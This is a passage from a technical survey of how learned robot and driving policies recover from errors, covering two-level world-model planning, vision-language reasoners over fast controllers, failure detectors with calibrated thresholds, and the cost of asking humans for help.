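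Long plans are hard to make because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with length, and because each prediction builds on earlier ones, so errors accumulate. Zhou and colleagues' system, ID-WM, therefore plans on two levels. An upper model generates states that the agent could reach within 25 steps, without specifying the actions. It turns a random list of numbers into one such state, and CEM searches over these lists for a chain of five intermediate states that ends near the goal. A lower model then predicts the effect of individual actions, and a second CEM search finds the actions that lead from each intermediate state to the next. After working through the chain, the system plans a new one from its current state.

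Zhou and colleagues penalise unusual vectors in the upper-level search. Without this penalty, the planner could favour transitions that the model generates but that are physically impossible, such as a block jumping across the table.

The success rates below come from versions of Push-T in which the system receives exact positions instead of images:

| Goal | Copying | Planning on one level | ID-WM |
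|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 100% | 19% | 100% |
| Random | 21% | 21% | 77% |
| Random, with rotated and shifted training data | 15% | 10% | 100% |

Copying was already perfect on a familiar goal, so planning could add nothing there. Copying failed in most trials on unfamiliar goals, while two-level planning usually succeeded. In terms of the car example, the random goals are mainly a change of destination, so they do not show how well ID-WM would recover from a push in the middle of a task, although its repeated replanning should help.

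The middle column shows that planning is not robust in itself. A planner with only one level did far worse than copying on the familiar goal, because the task often takes more than a hundred steps. This helps explain why SAILOR and *Back on Track* use their planners only for a few steps of correction, starting from actions that a policy has already proposed.

Planning from camera images was much harder. With random goals, ID-WM succeeded in 26% of trials from images, while one-level planning never succeeded. When the goal was only 25 steps away, ID-WM succeeded in 90% of trials and one-level planning in 84%. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their search takes longer than a reactive policy and becomes harder as the description of the state grows.

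## The case for a slower reasoner above a fast controller

Suppose the car turns into a street blocked by a fallen tree. It stops in front of the trunk and stays there, because its policy can only follow the lane. Its steering works, but its subgoal is to reach the far end of a blocked street. Supporters of a slower reasoner think many failures of learned agents are like this. They put a large vision-language model above the fast policy to watch the scene, work out what has gone wrong and issue a new instruction, such as "reverse and take the next left".

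A vision-language model uses what it learned from text and images on the web and usually proposes a course of action in words, whereas planning with a world model means searching for the movement with the best predicted result. The vision-language model may have learned that a fallen tree will not move by itself, which a world model trained on a few hundred robot runs is unlikely to have learned. But the vision-language model is bad at estimating whether the car will fit through the gap beside the trunk.

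### Two speeds in one robot

Large models are too slow to control a joint directly, so several companies have split the work between two networks. The humanoid robot maker Figure announced Helix in February 2025. Its slow layer is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that runs seven to nine times a second. Its fast layer has 80 million parameters and outputs movements 200 times a second. The slow layer passes down a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the scene and the instruction, and the fast layer acts on it until the next one arrives. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) has a similar design, with a vision-language model that runs 10 times a second and an action network that runs 120 times a second. The action network receives the internal features that the vision-language model computes from the images and the instruction.

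We can learn little from either design about wrong subgoals, because training shapes both layers together and nothing requires the vector to contain anything like "the drawer is stuck, so try the other one". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) is closer to the view described here. Its Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 model breaks a request into steps, checks progress and sends instructions in ordinary language to a VLA, which moves the robot.

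In January 2026, Figure introduced Helix 02, which adds a third layer that runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance and whole-body coordination. This layer sits below the two from the previous version, so it helps with movement but not with choosing subgoals.

Most public evidence for these systems does not isolate what the slow layer contributes. Figure showed Helix 02 emptying and refilling a dishwasher, but the demonstration does not show how well the system would do without its slow layer. NVIDIA compared GR00T N1 with policies that were smaller and lacked its pretraining, so differences in performance could have come from either of those factors. Google DeepMind did vary the reasoner, and its robots did better on long tasks with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 than with a general-purpose Gemini model in the same role. More detailed ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one part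 at a time, come from work on navigation and driving.

### Wrong step or wrong movement?

In the R2R-CE benchmark, a robot in a simulated building follows a written route, such as "leave the bedroom, pass the sofa and stop at the stairs". If it ends up in the kitchen, it may have wrongly registered the sofa as passed, or it may have tracked its progress correctly but moved badly. DAgger supplies the expert's next movement in both cases, which doesn't identify the mistake the robot made.

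*From Routes to Steps* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Route2Step, a system that divides the problem between two models of 3 billion parameters each. The first handles the part that changes more slowly. It reads the instruction and up to 16 images from the whole journey, then names the current step and labels the situation "Normal" or "Recovering". The second receives this message and up to eight recent images, and outputs up to three movements.

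To train the first model to handle off-route states, the researchers tied each step to a place in the building and kept that step as the correct answer until the robot reached the place, however far it wandered. They gave the second model expert movements only where it had repeatedly failed to carry out a step despite being told the correct one.

| Extra training after the demonstrations | Success on R2R-CE |
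|---|---|
| None | 48.1% |
| 190,000 labels for the current step | 50.6% |
| 11,500 states with expert movements | 49.4% |
| 200,000 states with expert movements, as in DAgger | 49.8% |
| 190,000 step labels and 11,500 states with expert movements | 55.3% |

Correcting the step alone added 2.5 percentage points, and correcting the movements alone added 1.3 with the smaller set. Correcting both added 7.2, well over the two separate gains combined. Wrong subgoals therefore do cause failures in this benchmark, but fixing them helps much less if the robot cannot carry out the right step from an unfamiliar place.

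A small test on a four-legged robot gave a similar result. On a 120-word indoor route with seven steps, an existing policy called StreamVLN completed an average of 2.2 steps. With the current step added to its input, it averaged 4.0 steps but still did not finish the route in any of five trials. The full Route2Step system finished the route in three of five.

Huang and colleagues also added the current step to the input of four existing navigation policies in simulation. This is one of the cleanest tests of a slow layer, because they did not retrain the fast policies. Success rose from 42.5% to 47.4% for the weakest policy, but only from 56.8% to 57.4% for the strongest. The two in between gained 2.5 and 1.1 points, so the benefit shrank with each stronger policy.

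The researchers tested whether a single larger model could replace the two by training one with 7 billion parameters on the same data. On off-route histories, it identified the current step slightly more often than Route2Step's first model did (55.6% against 54.1%), yet it completed only 50.7% of routes. They conclude that a model can identify the current step without using that information well, and that stating the step explicitly helps. However, the single model received eight images spread over the whole journey, while Route2Step's second model received images from only the last 40 observations. Some of the gap in completed routes may come from the single model seeing less of the recent past.

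The same figures show that when the agent is off route, the slow layer identifies the right step only a little more than half the time, counting neighbouring steps as wrong.

### When recovery mode spoils a good run

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of the "Recovering" label by running 1,839 routes twice, once with the label working and once with it fixed at "Normal". The slow model used the "Recovering" label at least once on 791 of the routes. On those routes, recovery mode turned 121 failures into successes and 84 successes into failures, a net gain of 37.

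Without recovery mode, 508 of the 791 routes ended in failure and 283 in success. The label therefore turned 24% of failures into successes and 30% of successes into failures. It produced a net gain only because failures were much more common among the routes where it was active. If both rates stayed the same, it would cause more failures than it prevented once the policy could finish about 45% of those routes by itself. *Back on Track* turned 45% of failures into successes and fewer than 5% of successes into failures.

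Some of these reversals probably have little to do with recovery. A different movement early in a route can change everything the robot sees afterwards, which would produce reversals in both directions even if the label were useless. Chance alone would give a net difference of 37 or more about once in a hundred such experiments, so the benefit is probably real, but it is small compared with the number of reversals.

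### Returning to the last confirmed place

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Progress*, use a stronger reasoner and check its subgoals against what the robot has done. In their system, LeaP-VLN, a large vision-language model splits the route into short instructions. A model with 4 billion parameters carries out each instruction and signals when it thinks it has finished. The large model then looks at the images from that attempt and chooses one of three verdicts:

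- If the step is complete, it saves the position as an anchor and issues the next step.
- If the step is unfinished but the robot is on the route, it issues an instruction for the rest of the step.
- If the robot has left the route, it sends the robot back to the last anchor.

At the anchor, the robot looks all around, and the large model picks the best direction for a second attempt. The smaller model starts that attempt with an empty image history, which avoids the problem that *MOON* describes in an earlier system.

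This loop of checking and returning raised success from 66.7% to 67.5% on R2R-CE and from 67.9% to 69.6% on RxR-CE, a benchmark with longer routes. The robot also travelled further on RxR-CE because it had to walk back. Training the small model to judge its own progress helped more, adding 5.0 points on R2R-CE and 2.7 on RxR-CE. Because this training needs no extra component at run time, the gain supports the rival view that a fast policy can learn much of the skill.

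Splitting the route into steps raised success on RxR-CE from 62.5% to 67.9% but lowered it slightly on R2R-CE, from 67.0% to 66.7%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to R2R-CE's shorter, simpler routes, where the extra handovers create more chances for error. The small model had also trained on unsplit instructions for R2R-CE.

The large model checks progress only after a stop signal, so a robot that walks past the stairs gets no correction until it issues one.

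### A reasoner on call in a car

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that calls on its reasoner only when the ordinary policy has run out of acceptable ideas. The policy proposes several paths, and a rule-based checker scores each one as

gates × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × lane keeping) / 12

The gates are multipliers that fall to zero if the path would soon hit something, pass too close to a pedestrian or end off the road. If any path scores above a threshold, the car takes the highest-scoring one. Otherwise the system calls a vision-language model, Claude Opus 5 in the main experiments.

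The model receives images from the front camera, the route, and the checker's reasons for rejecting the paths. It chooses from a library of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing, or borrowing the next lane to pass an obstacle. Ordinary software then works out exact paths for that manoeuvre, and the checker scores them. If the checker rejects them all, the model receives the reasons and chooses again. If the third choice also fails, the car brakes.

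On Fail2Drive, a simulated benchmark that pairs ordinary routes with unusual versions of them, the system raised the success rate of a learned driving policy called SparseDriveV2 from 63.4% to 83.4%. Adding the parts one at a time shows where the 20 points came from:

| System | Success | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the checker, braking if it rejects every path | 60.0% | 0.095 |
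| With better detection of objects as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With random manoeuvres instead of braking | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| With manoeuvres chosen by the vision-language model | 77.0% | 0.125 |
| Full system, with exact path search and feedback from the checker | 83.4% | 0.145 |

More than half of the gain came before the reasoner chose any manoeuvre. SparseDriveV2 uses only cameras, while the added detector also uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The reasoner then added up to 9.4 points, mainly by getting the car moving again when it would otherwise have stayed still. Feedback mattered a good deal, since success reached only 77.3% when the reasoner had the same limit of three calls but was given no reasons for the rejections.

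Collisions rose from 0.050 to 0.145 per route when recovery manoeuvres replaced braking. A car is more likely to hit something while driving around an obstacle than while stopped. For a passenger, a higher completion rate may not justify nearly three times as many collisions.

The test with another policy, BridgeDrive, is fairer in one respect, because BridgeDrive already uses lidar. Its success rate rose from 75.0% to 85.3% on the unusual routes but only from 95.0% to 95.3% on the ordinary ones. This fits the view that a reasoner should help most in situations the policy's training didn't cover.

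In one example, a vehicle blocks the lane and Claude Opus 5 first tries to pass on the right. When that fails, it reverses to make room, tries the right again and gets through. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, switches between manoeuvres in the same scene but keeps misjudging which way the other vehicle is moving, and the run ends in a collision and a timeout. In tight spaces where none of the library's 15 manoeuvres fits, the car stops and stays stopped.

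### Choosing a repair by its predicted result

Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ForkCast*, also choose from a short menu of repairs, but they use a world model instead of reasoning in language. At each decision, their robot arm has up to three options:

- continue with the VLA's proposed action chunk;
- move the camera to see the target better and ask the VLA again;
- have a conventional motion planner reach for the target's present position.

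For each option, the world model predicts the scene 64 control steps ahead and a second network scores the predicted progress. The robot takes the highest-scoring option. Continuing is one of the options, so the system has no separate failure detector.

The researchers hid the target behind a thin pillar in some simulated runs and moved it by 4 cm in others. Over 60 such runs, success rose from 13.3% with the VLA alone to 30.0% with the method. This is an increase from 8 successes to 18, and the 95% intervals overlap (7% to 24% and 20% to 43%). Always reaching for the target's current position gave 21.7%. In 30 runs with no disturbance, success rose from 53.3% to 76.7%, so the method also corrects the VLA's ordinary mistakes.

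Wen and colleagues also tested an idealised chooser that tried every option from the same simulated state and picked the one that actually made the most progress. It succeeded in 31.7% of the disturbed runs, only one run more than ForkCast, so better predictions of progress would have helped very little in this test. Most of the remaining failures called for a repair that was not among the options, and a reasoner that can propose new subgoals might help with those.

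### Deciding while the world moves

AutoAgent0's calls to Claude Opus 5 for a recovery manoeuvre took a median of 4.2 seconds. A car at 30 kilometres an hour travels about 35 metres in that time. In the experiments, the simulator paused until the answer arrived, so the car didn't move. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results therefore don't show that the car would be safe during a real delay of this length.

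The usual argument for this design is that a subgoal goes out of date more slowly than a movement. "Pass the tree on the left" is probably still good advice after four seconds, whereas a steering angle is not. The fast controller can also brake to give the reasoner more time. In one AutoAgent0 run, GPT-6 Astra wrongly judged that a blocking vehicle was moving, so it braked and waited, then corrected the error and went round. Waiting for the reasoner works when stopping is safe, but the fast controller has to act alone when a pedestrian steps out or a cup is already sliding off a tray.

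Search has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Back on Track* takes 108 milliseconds to produce a plan. ForkCast takes 1.44 seconds to compare three options, not counting the time to generate them or move the camera. Raising the camera on the physical robot adds about five seconds.

One remedy is to train the fast layer to expect old information. When Figure trained Helix, it gave the fast layer summaries that lagged behind its camera images by about as much as they would on the robot. *VLASH* (2025) addresses a similar delay inside a single VLA, which computes the next action chunk while the robot carries out the current one. By the time the new chunk is ready, the arm has moved. VLASH therefore adds the queued movements to the arm's current position and gives the VLA the position where the new chunk will begin. *VLASH* reports that robots finished tasks up to twice as fast and reacted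 up to 17 times faster than when they stopped to compute each chunk, with no loss of accuracy.

This correction covers only the robot's own motion. If the arm will move 3 centimetres during the delay, the VLA can allow for that exactly, but if someone also moves the cup, the VLA is still working from an image of the cup's old position.

Benchmarks that pause the world while the agent plans do not measure these problems. The DynaGoal tests in *Fast-JEPA* (2026), a paper on faster planning with world models, measure them in two ways. In the Shift tests, conditions change during the run, and each plan is delayed by the number of simulated steps that matches its actual computation time. Until the plan is available, the agent continues with earlier actions or holds still. In the Deadline tests, the agent has to reach the goal before its combined planning and movement time exceeds a limit.

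On the Shift version of Push-T, planning averaged 775 milliseconds with LeWM, an existing world model, and 13.6 milliseconds with Fast-JEPA. If the world advanced ten steps a second, planning would last almost eight steps with LeWM and less than one with Fast-JEPA. A four-second call to a vision-language model would last 40 steps, and a run in the Deadline tests has at most 50.

### Agents on websites and in software

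Language-model agents that operate websites and other software are under much less time pressure, because a web page usually waits while the agent thinks. But they can't always try an action and go back, because some actions, such as sending a message or deleting a record, can't be undone. Search-based agents avoid some of this risk by using a model to predict the page each candidate action would lead to, and taking only the best action. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, found that predicting only the next page helped little, raising an agent's success on the web benchmark WebArena-Lite from 72.7% to 73.1%. They instead trained a model to look several steps ahead and warn the agent only when it predicts that the proposed action will lead to failure. The warning describes the problem, so the agent can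 choose again before acting. With these warnings, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 80.4% of tasks on WebArena-Lite, and its success on text-based simulated science experiments rose from 54.6% to 78.9%. The warning model had trained on other tasks from the same two environments, so it had seen many of their typical traps. Training it by trial and error also required a separate copy of the websites for each task, because changes made in one run could otherwise interfere with another.

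## The case for noticing unfamiliar states and returning, stopping or asking

Policies, world models and vision-language models all learn from data and become unreliable in situations far from it. On this view, an agent should notice when a situation is unfamiliar and do something simple, such as going back to a familiar state, ignoring a faulty camera, stopping, or asking a person. It should not attempt a clever recovery, because none of its parts has learned about the situation.

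Noticing a problem also seems easier than solving it. In *Back on Track*, for example, the monitor worked better than the planner. But most detectors learn from data too, so they may also be unreliable in unfamiliar states.

### What the detectors measure

A detector scores the agent's situation and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. One common score is the disagreement within an ensemble of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks give nearly the same answer where training data are plentiful, but may disagree where data are scarce. For example, five steering networks might output 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 degrees in the middle of the lane, and 2, 4, 5, 9 and 12 degrees beside the kerb. The standard deviation rises from less than 0.1 degrees to 3.6. However, networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer.

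Reconstruction error measures how unusual an image looks. A network compresses the image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. It learns to do this well for images like those in its training data, so a poor copy suggests that the image contains something new. The new thing may be a hazard, such as a pedestrian, or something harmless, such as graffiti on a wall.

A world model makes it possible to compare an observation with a prediction. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use a model that estimates the compressed state z twice. The estimate p(z | h) uses only the history h, and q(z | h, x) also uses the new observation x. Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

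surprise = KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

Surprise is zero if the observation leaves the prediction unchanged, and it grows the more the observation changes the prediction. A familiar image can therefore be surprising, such as a view from the middle of the lane when the car was at the kerb a moment ago.

A policy may also be in trouble if its successive plans disagree. In the experiments of *FailureSpot* (2026), the VLA π0 predicts 50 actions, carries out five and predicts again, so the last 45 actions of the old plan overlap with the first 45 of the new one. The plans disagree if, for example, the old one passes to the left of a cup and the new one to the right. This check needs no examples of failure, but it can't be used with a VLA that outputs one action at a time, and it will miss a policy that heads steadily for the wrong drawer. Some versions compare many sampled plans at each step. In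 *VLA-FAIL* (2026), the baseline methods used 32 samples and had to run on recordings because they were too slow for a moving robot.

These four scores measure how unusual a run is rather than how likely it is to fail. *SAFE* (2025) estimates whether the current run will fail, using a small network trained on the VLA's internal activations from runs labelled as successes or failures.

### Setting the threshold

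Conformal calibration sets the threshold using successful runs. Suppose developers record the highest score in each of 19 successful runs that the detector did not train on. The top two are 0.71 and 0.62, and the developers set the threshold at 0.62. The highest score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.62 only if it takes one of the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. With n runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of the recorded scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

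This argument holds no matter how poor the detector is. Even random scores would meet the target, because it applies only to successful runs and does not limit how many failures the detector misses.

*SAFE* uses a threshold that changes during the run. At time t, the threshold is μ_t + h_t, where μ_t is the average score of successful runs at that time and h_t is a margin. This allows for scores that naturally rise during a difficult part of the task.

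*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that the limit on false alarms depends on exchangeability. Runs are exchangeable if reordering the new run and the calibration runs would not change their joint probability. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, so the limit is no longer guaranteed in the conditions where developers most want an alarm. Suppose unusual light adds 0.15 to every score without affecting the driving. If eight of the 19 runs had peaked above 0.47, about 40% of successful runs would now set off the alarm. If the light lowered the scores instead, the alarm would miss more failures.

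Combining detectors can catch more kinds of failure, but it can also increase false alarms. *VLA-FAIL* raises an alarm if either of two scores crosses its threshold, so if each score has a false-alarm rate of 10%, the combined rate can be as high as 20%.

### How well detectors work on new tasks

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested whether detectors warn of a mistake before it happens. Their own detector, VLA-TuG, uses the internal activations of a vision-language-action (VLA) model and adds only 0.12 milliseconds per step. It learns from the part of each failed run before the mistake, so it recognises what leads to a failure rather than what a failed run looks like. A vision-language model identified the time of each mistake from video.

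The scores below are the percentage of failures that each detector caught at or before the mistake, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that flagged runs at random at the start would score 20%.

| Detector | Basis of the score | Familiar skills | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | Activations before past mistakes | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| *SAFE* | Activations in successful and failed runs | 62.5% | 30.1% |
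| Mahalanobis distance | Closeness to past failures rather than past successes | 71.2% | 15.9% |
| STAC | Inconsistency between successive plans | 24.6% | 21.5% |

The distance measure was the best of these four on familiar skills and the worst on a new one. VLA-TuG's score dropped less, but still by over 40%. On a physical robot, its score fell from 47.6% on familiar tasks to 25.8% on a new one.

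Podolinsky and colleagues also tested the thresholds on 14 splits of the simulated tasks. A conformal method like the one in the example met its false-alarm target in 57–71% of the splits on familiar tasks, and in at most 21% on unseen tasks. The method can miss its target even on familiar tasks because its guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the developers might have collected.

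VLA-TuG sets targets for both false alarms and timely detections, and it returns no threshold if the calibration data cannot support both with 90% confidence. It returned none in four to seven of the 14 splits, depending on the target. In the others, its thresholds always met the false-alarm target on familiar tasks and met it in 40–86% of splits on unseen tasks. Part of its advantage over the simpler method may come from skipping the hardest splits, since the simpler method had to return a threshold for all of them. Still, developers benefit from learning before deployment that a detector can't meet its targets.

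On real robots, distribution shift can make a failure detector score worse than predicting failure every time. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) calibrated the detector *SAFE* on ordinary runs, then tested it with clutter, new objects, different lighting and changed starting positions. For π0, its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, averaged 0.41 over nine alarm settings. Predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed.

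The SAFECAST method adds runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration data. This raised F1 to 0.54 for π0, still below the constant guess. For another VLA, π0-FAST, it raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the constant guess of 0.77. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that performance may still drop under changes the added runs do not represent, so developers again have to anticipate what will go wrong.

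### Returning to a goal imagined beforehand

Some VLAs generate an image of the near future and then choose actions that lead towards it. If someone knocks the robot's arm aside, such a policy generates its next goal image from an unfamiliar view, and the goal itself may be wrong. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Familiar Future*, avoid this by generating the goals before the robot moves. Their method, B2FF, leaves the VLA unchanged and works as follows:

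1. From the undisturbed starting image, the VLA generates a chain of 12 future images, each based on the one before.
2. When recovery begins, a selector compares up to five of these images, from one step behind the current stage of the task to four steps ahead.
3. The selector picks the image that seems most likely to lead to success, and the VLA uses it as a fixed goal for the next five action chunks.
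4. The VLA then goes back to generating its own goals.

The actions still respond to the current camera view, and only the goal comes from the earlier images. To train the selector, the researchers created 400 disturbances in simulation, tried each candidate image and recorded which ones led to success.

The researchers tested B2FF on 480 simulated runs from the LIBERO benchmark. In each run, they shifted the gripper by 4 to 10 centimetres, moved an object by up to 6 centimetres or tipped it over. Average success rose from 56.3% with the VLA alone to 74.0% with B2FF, but the researchers told B2FF when to start recovering. When it had to detect the disturbance from the robot's joint and gripper readings, the gain shrank by more than half, to a success rate of 64.4%. The gap was larger on the longest tasks, where success was 87.5% with the correct timing and 63.3% with the detector.

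In a separate test on one group of tasks, recovery helped less the later it started. Success was 73.3% when recovery started on time, 65.8% after a delay of 10 steps and 58.3% after 40 steps. The VLA alone also achieved 58.3% on these tasks, so the longest delay removed the whole benefit.

On one group of tasks, B2FF outperformed training the VLA to recover. Shin and colleagues fine-tuned the VLA in three ways using the same number of recovery runs. Fine-tuning lowered success after a disturbance from 52.5% to between 25.0% and 48.3%, whereas B2FF raised it to 69.2%. This is evidence against adding recoveries to the policy's training data when such data are scarce, but it does not show what a larger and more varied set would achieve.

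On a physical robot, B2FF succeeded in 55 of 90 disturbed trials after the researchers tuned the selector on 35 real disturbances. Speed is a serious limitation, since generating the initial images took about 190 seconds and an ordinary call to the VLA took 7.5 seconds.

### Ignoring a bad observation

If glare blinds a camera, the car may still be in the middle of the lane and have nowhere to return to. Zollicoffer and colleagues therefore try to keep the bad observation out of the agent's decision. Their method, WISER, looks for the combination of sensors with the lowest surprise under the world model, and the policy acts on those sensors alone. During training, the researchers hide sensors at random so that the agent learns to act without some of them.

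For an agent with a single camera, WISER rejects an image if its reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal. It then tries to clean the image and tests the result. If the cleaned image also fails, the agent relies on the world model's prediction until an acceptable image arrives.

In simulated driving with glare, blocked views, jitter and other faults, WISER generally kept the agent's reward higher than the alternatives did. However, in the tests with several sensors, at least one was always unaffected. Choosing the least surprising sensor also favours readings that match the prediction. If a gust pushes the car to the kerb, a working camera will show a surprising position, while a frozen one may still show the middle of the lane. The agent could then rely on the frozen camera and miss that it needs to recover.

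In *Dreaming the Unseen*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a world model's predictions to finish a task after someone has moved an object. Suppose a robot is about to pour tea and the cup slides 20 centimetres to the left. The system detects a large gap between compressed versions of the predicted and actual observations, then waits for the cup to settle. A separate tracker measures the displacement, and the arm moves 20 centimetres to the left too. The hand and cup are now in the same relative position as in the demonstrations, but the camera image as a whole is still unfamiliar. The policy therefore acts on the world model's predictions of what the camera would have shown if the cup had not moved, instead of the actual image.

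On ten simulated tasks, this method succeeded in 73.8% of disturbed runs, compared with 23.9% for a policy that had the same tracking but no imagined observations. But the simulation did not test detection, because an oracle (code with direct access to the simulator's true state) replaced the detector and the tracker. The oracle moved the arm by the right amount and decided when to move it back. The result therefore supports using imagined observations after a perfect diagnosis.

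The physical tests did use the detector and tracker. Over three tasks with ten trials each, the system succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, compared with one for tracking alone. The detector's threshold was six times as high for pressing a button as for stacking blocks, so a new task would probably need its own setting. Hu and colleagues also say that the system struggles with repeated disturbances and with a slipping gripper. The policy can't detect a second change while it is acting on predictions.

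### Unfamiliar is not the same as failing

A policy often works in an unfamiliar scene. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained their detector for π0 partly on 87 simulated runs with distracting objects or reworded instructions, and 72 of those runs succeeded. An alarm that responded to every such change would have interrupted all 72. OpenVLA, an older VLA, succeeded less often, in 144 of 256 similar runs. Whether unfamiliarity causes failure therefore depends on the policy as well as the scene.

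Similarity to familiar states is also a poor guide to recovery. When Shin and colleagues replaced B2FF's selector with a rule that chose the stored image most like the current view, success averaged about 56%, the same as with no recovery method. Success was 62.3% when the goals were real images from earlier in the run. The learned selector did better because it had information about which goals led to success, though only from the same three kinds of disturbance as the test.

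Sometimes no familiar goal helps. In one group of tasks, the VLA alone succeeded in 47.5% of runs after an object tipped over, and B2FF succeeded in 40.0%. Choosing the best stored image in hindsight also gave 47.5%. Each figure comes from 40 runs, so the small decline may be chance, but B2FF did not solve the problem. The researchers also excluded disturbances that made the task impossible, which returning to a familiar position cannot repair.

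### Stopping or asking a person

When neither the policy nor a return to familiar ground can help, a person may still be able to. The cost depends on how often the robot asks. If a share f of runs would fail, and the detector catches a share D of failures and falsely flags a share F of successes, then

- share of runs with a call = fD + (1 − f)F
- share of calls that are justified = fD / [fD + (1 − f)F]

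Suppose D is 70% and F is 10%. With two minutes of human time per call, 1,000 runs would require the following:

| Runs that would fail | Calls | Justified calls | Human time per failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 88% | 2.3 minutes |
| 5% | 130 | 27% | 7.4 minutes |
| 1% | 106 | 7% | 30 minutes |

Reducing failures from 5% to 1% hardly reduces how often the robots call a person, because most calls are false alarms. If one person is to supervise many robots, a better policy therefore needs a much more precise detector. The person may also stop taking the alarms seriously when most are false.

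Measured rates are scarce because studies of detectors usually focus on the alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest using the predicted type of failure to choose between stopping, retrying and handing over to a person, but they did not systematically evaluate these interventions. On unseen tasks with a physical robot, their detector identified the right type only 8% more often, in relative terms, than always guessing the most common type. Rajaprakash and colleagues leave human intervention to future work. *Back on Track* gives a rough indication of the possible workload, since a person would have had to respond in about two-thirds of its physical trials if every alarm had called for one.

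In the AutoAgent0 driving experiments, braking whenever the checker rejected every path prevented most collisions but left some cars stuck. That may be a good tradeoff for a passenger, provided the car can wait safely where it stops.

A robot arm can usually hold still over a table while a person looks at the camera feed. A walking robot in mid-stride may fall if it freezes, and a car on a motorway can't stop at once. At 100 kilometres an hour, hard braking on a dry road takes about 3.5 seconds and 50 metres. If ice cuts the deceleration to an eighth, stopping takes about 28 seconds and almost 400 metres, and something has to steer throughout. Zollicoffer and colleagues mention pulling over as a cautious response to a failed sensor, but to do that the car has to find the edge of the road and check for traffic, possibly using the same sensors that set off the alarm.

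## Do larger, more broadly trained policies already recover?

Most of the components described so far compensate for a policy that recovers badly on its own. If training on enough varied data teaches policies to recover, monitors, planners and reasoners will be much less necessary. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because researchers use "robustness" for both tolerating a shift and recovering from it.

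### Starting somewhere unfamiliar

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters the 40 simulated table-top tasks of the LIBERO benchmark in seven ways, changing the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the layout of the objects, the lighting, the background, the wording of the instruction or the quality of the images. It discards tasks that most of its baseline models could solve, leaving 10,030 variants. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) classes LIBERO-PRO, a smaller, 40-task benchmark, as the same kind of test.

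These benchmarks change the conditions before the run begins, so they mostly test tolerance. Changing the arm's starting position comes closest to testing recovery, because the arm may have to reach the object from a state that no demonstration passes through. But the arm hasn't dropped or knocked over anything, and it has no earlier step to repeat.

Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Faster-WAM*, compared their own policy with results from other papers. These are some of the success rates:

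| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Changed arm position | Changed camera | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.1% | 6.0% | 13.8% | 53.6% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 77.5% | 75.4% | 85.7% |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 89.7% | 23.4% | 71.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 83.0% | 40.9% | 69.5% |
| Faster-WAM | 98.3% | 58.3% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

π0 and its successor π0.5 perform almost equally well on the standard benchmark, but when the arm's position is changed, π0 nearly always fails and π0.5 usually succeeds. π0.5 achieves this improvement without a planner. This is consistent with *Back on Track*, where π0.5 still completed most trials after similar changes.

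The table does not show that scale caused the improvement, since the two policies differ in more than the amount of training data. Model size alone is also a poor explanation. When Fei and colleagues changed the arm's position, OpenVLA, built on a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, succeeded in 3.5% of trials. NORA, which has 3 billion parameters and was pretrained on the same large collection of robot data, succeeded in 37.0%.

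Broad training doesn't guarantee tolerance either. Fei and colleagues describe π0's pretraining as a diverse mixture intended to teach recovery behaviours as well as general skills, yet the version for LIBERO scored only 6.0%. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of demonstrations may have erased some of what it had learned. X-VLA has the best score in the table for a changed arm position but a very poor one for a changed camera, which one might not expect from a generally robust policy.

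Fei and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA on more than 20,000 extra successful runs, which they made by replaying the original LIBERO actions in altered scenes and keeping the runs that still worked. Success with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a changed starting position for the arm rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The extra runs showed familiar movements from new viewpoints, but none started the arm in a new position.

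A small change to the task can reveal that a policy has memorised a movement. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction from picking up one object to picking up another in the same scene, most policies still went for the original object, and success fell almost to zero. A policy that ignores its instruction when the scene looks familiar is unlikely to respond well to a new instruction from a monitor or reasoner.

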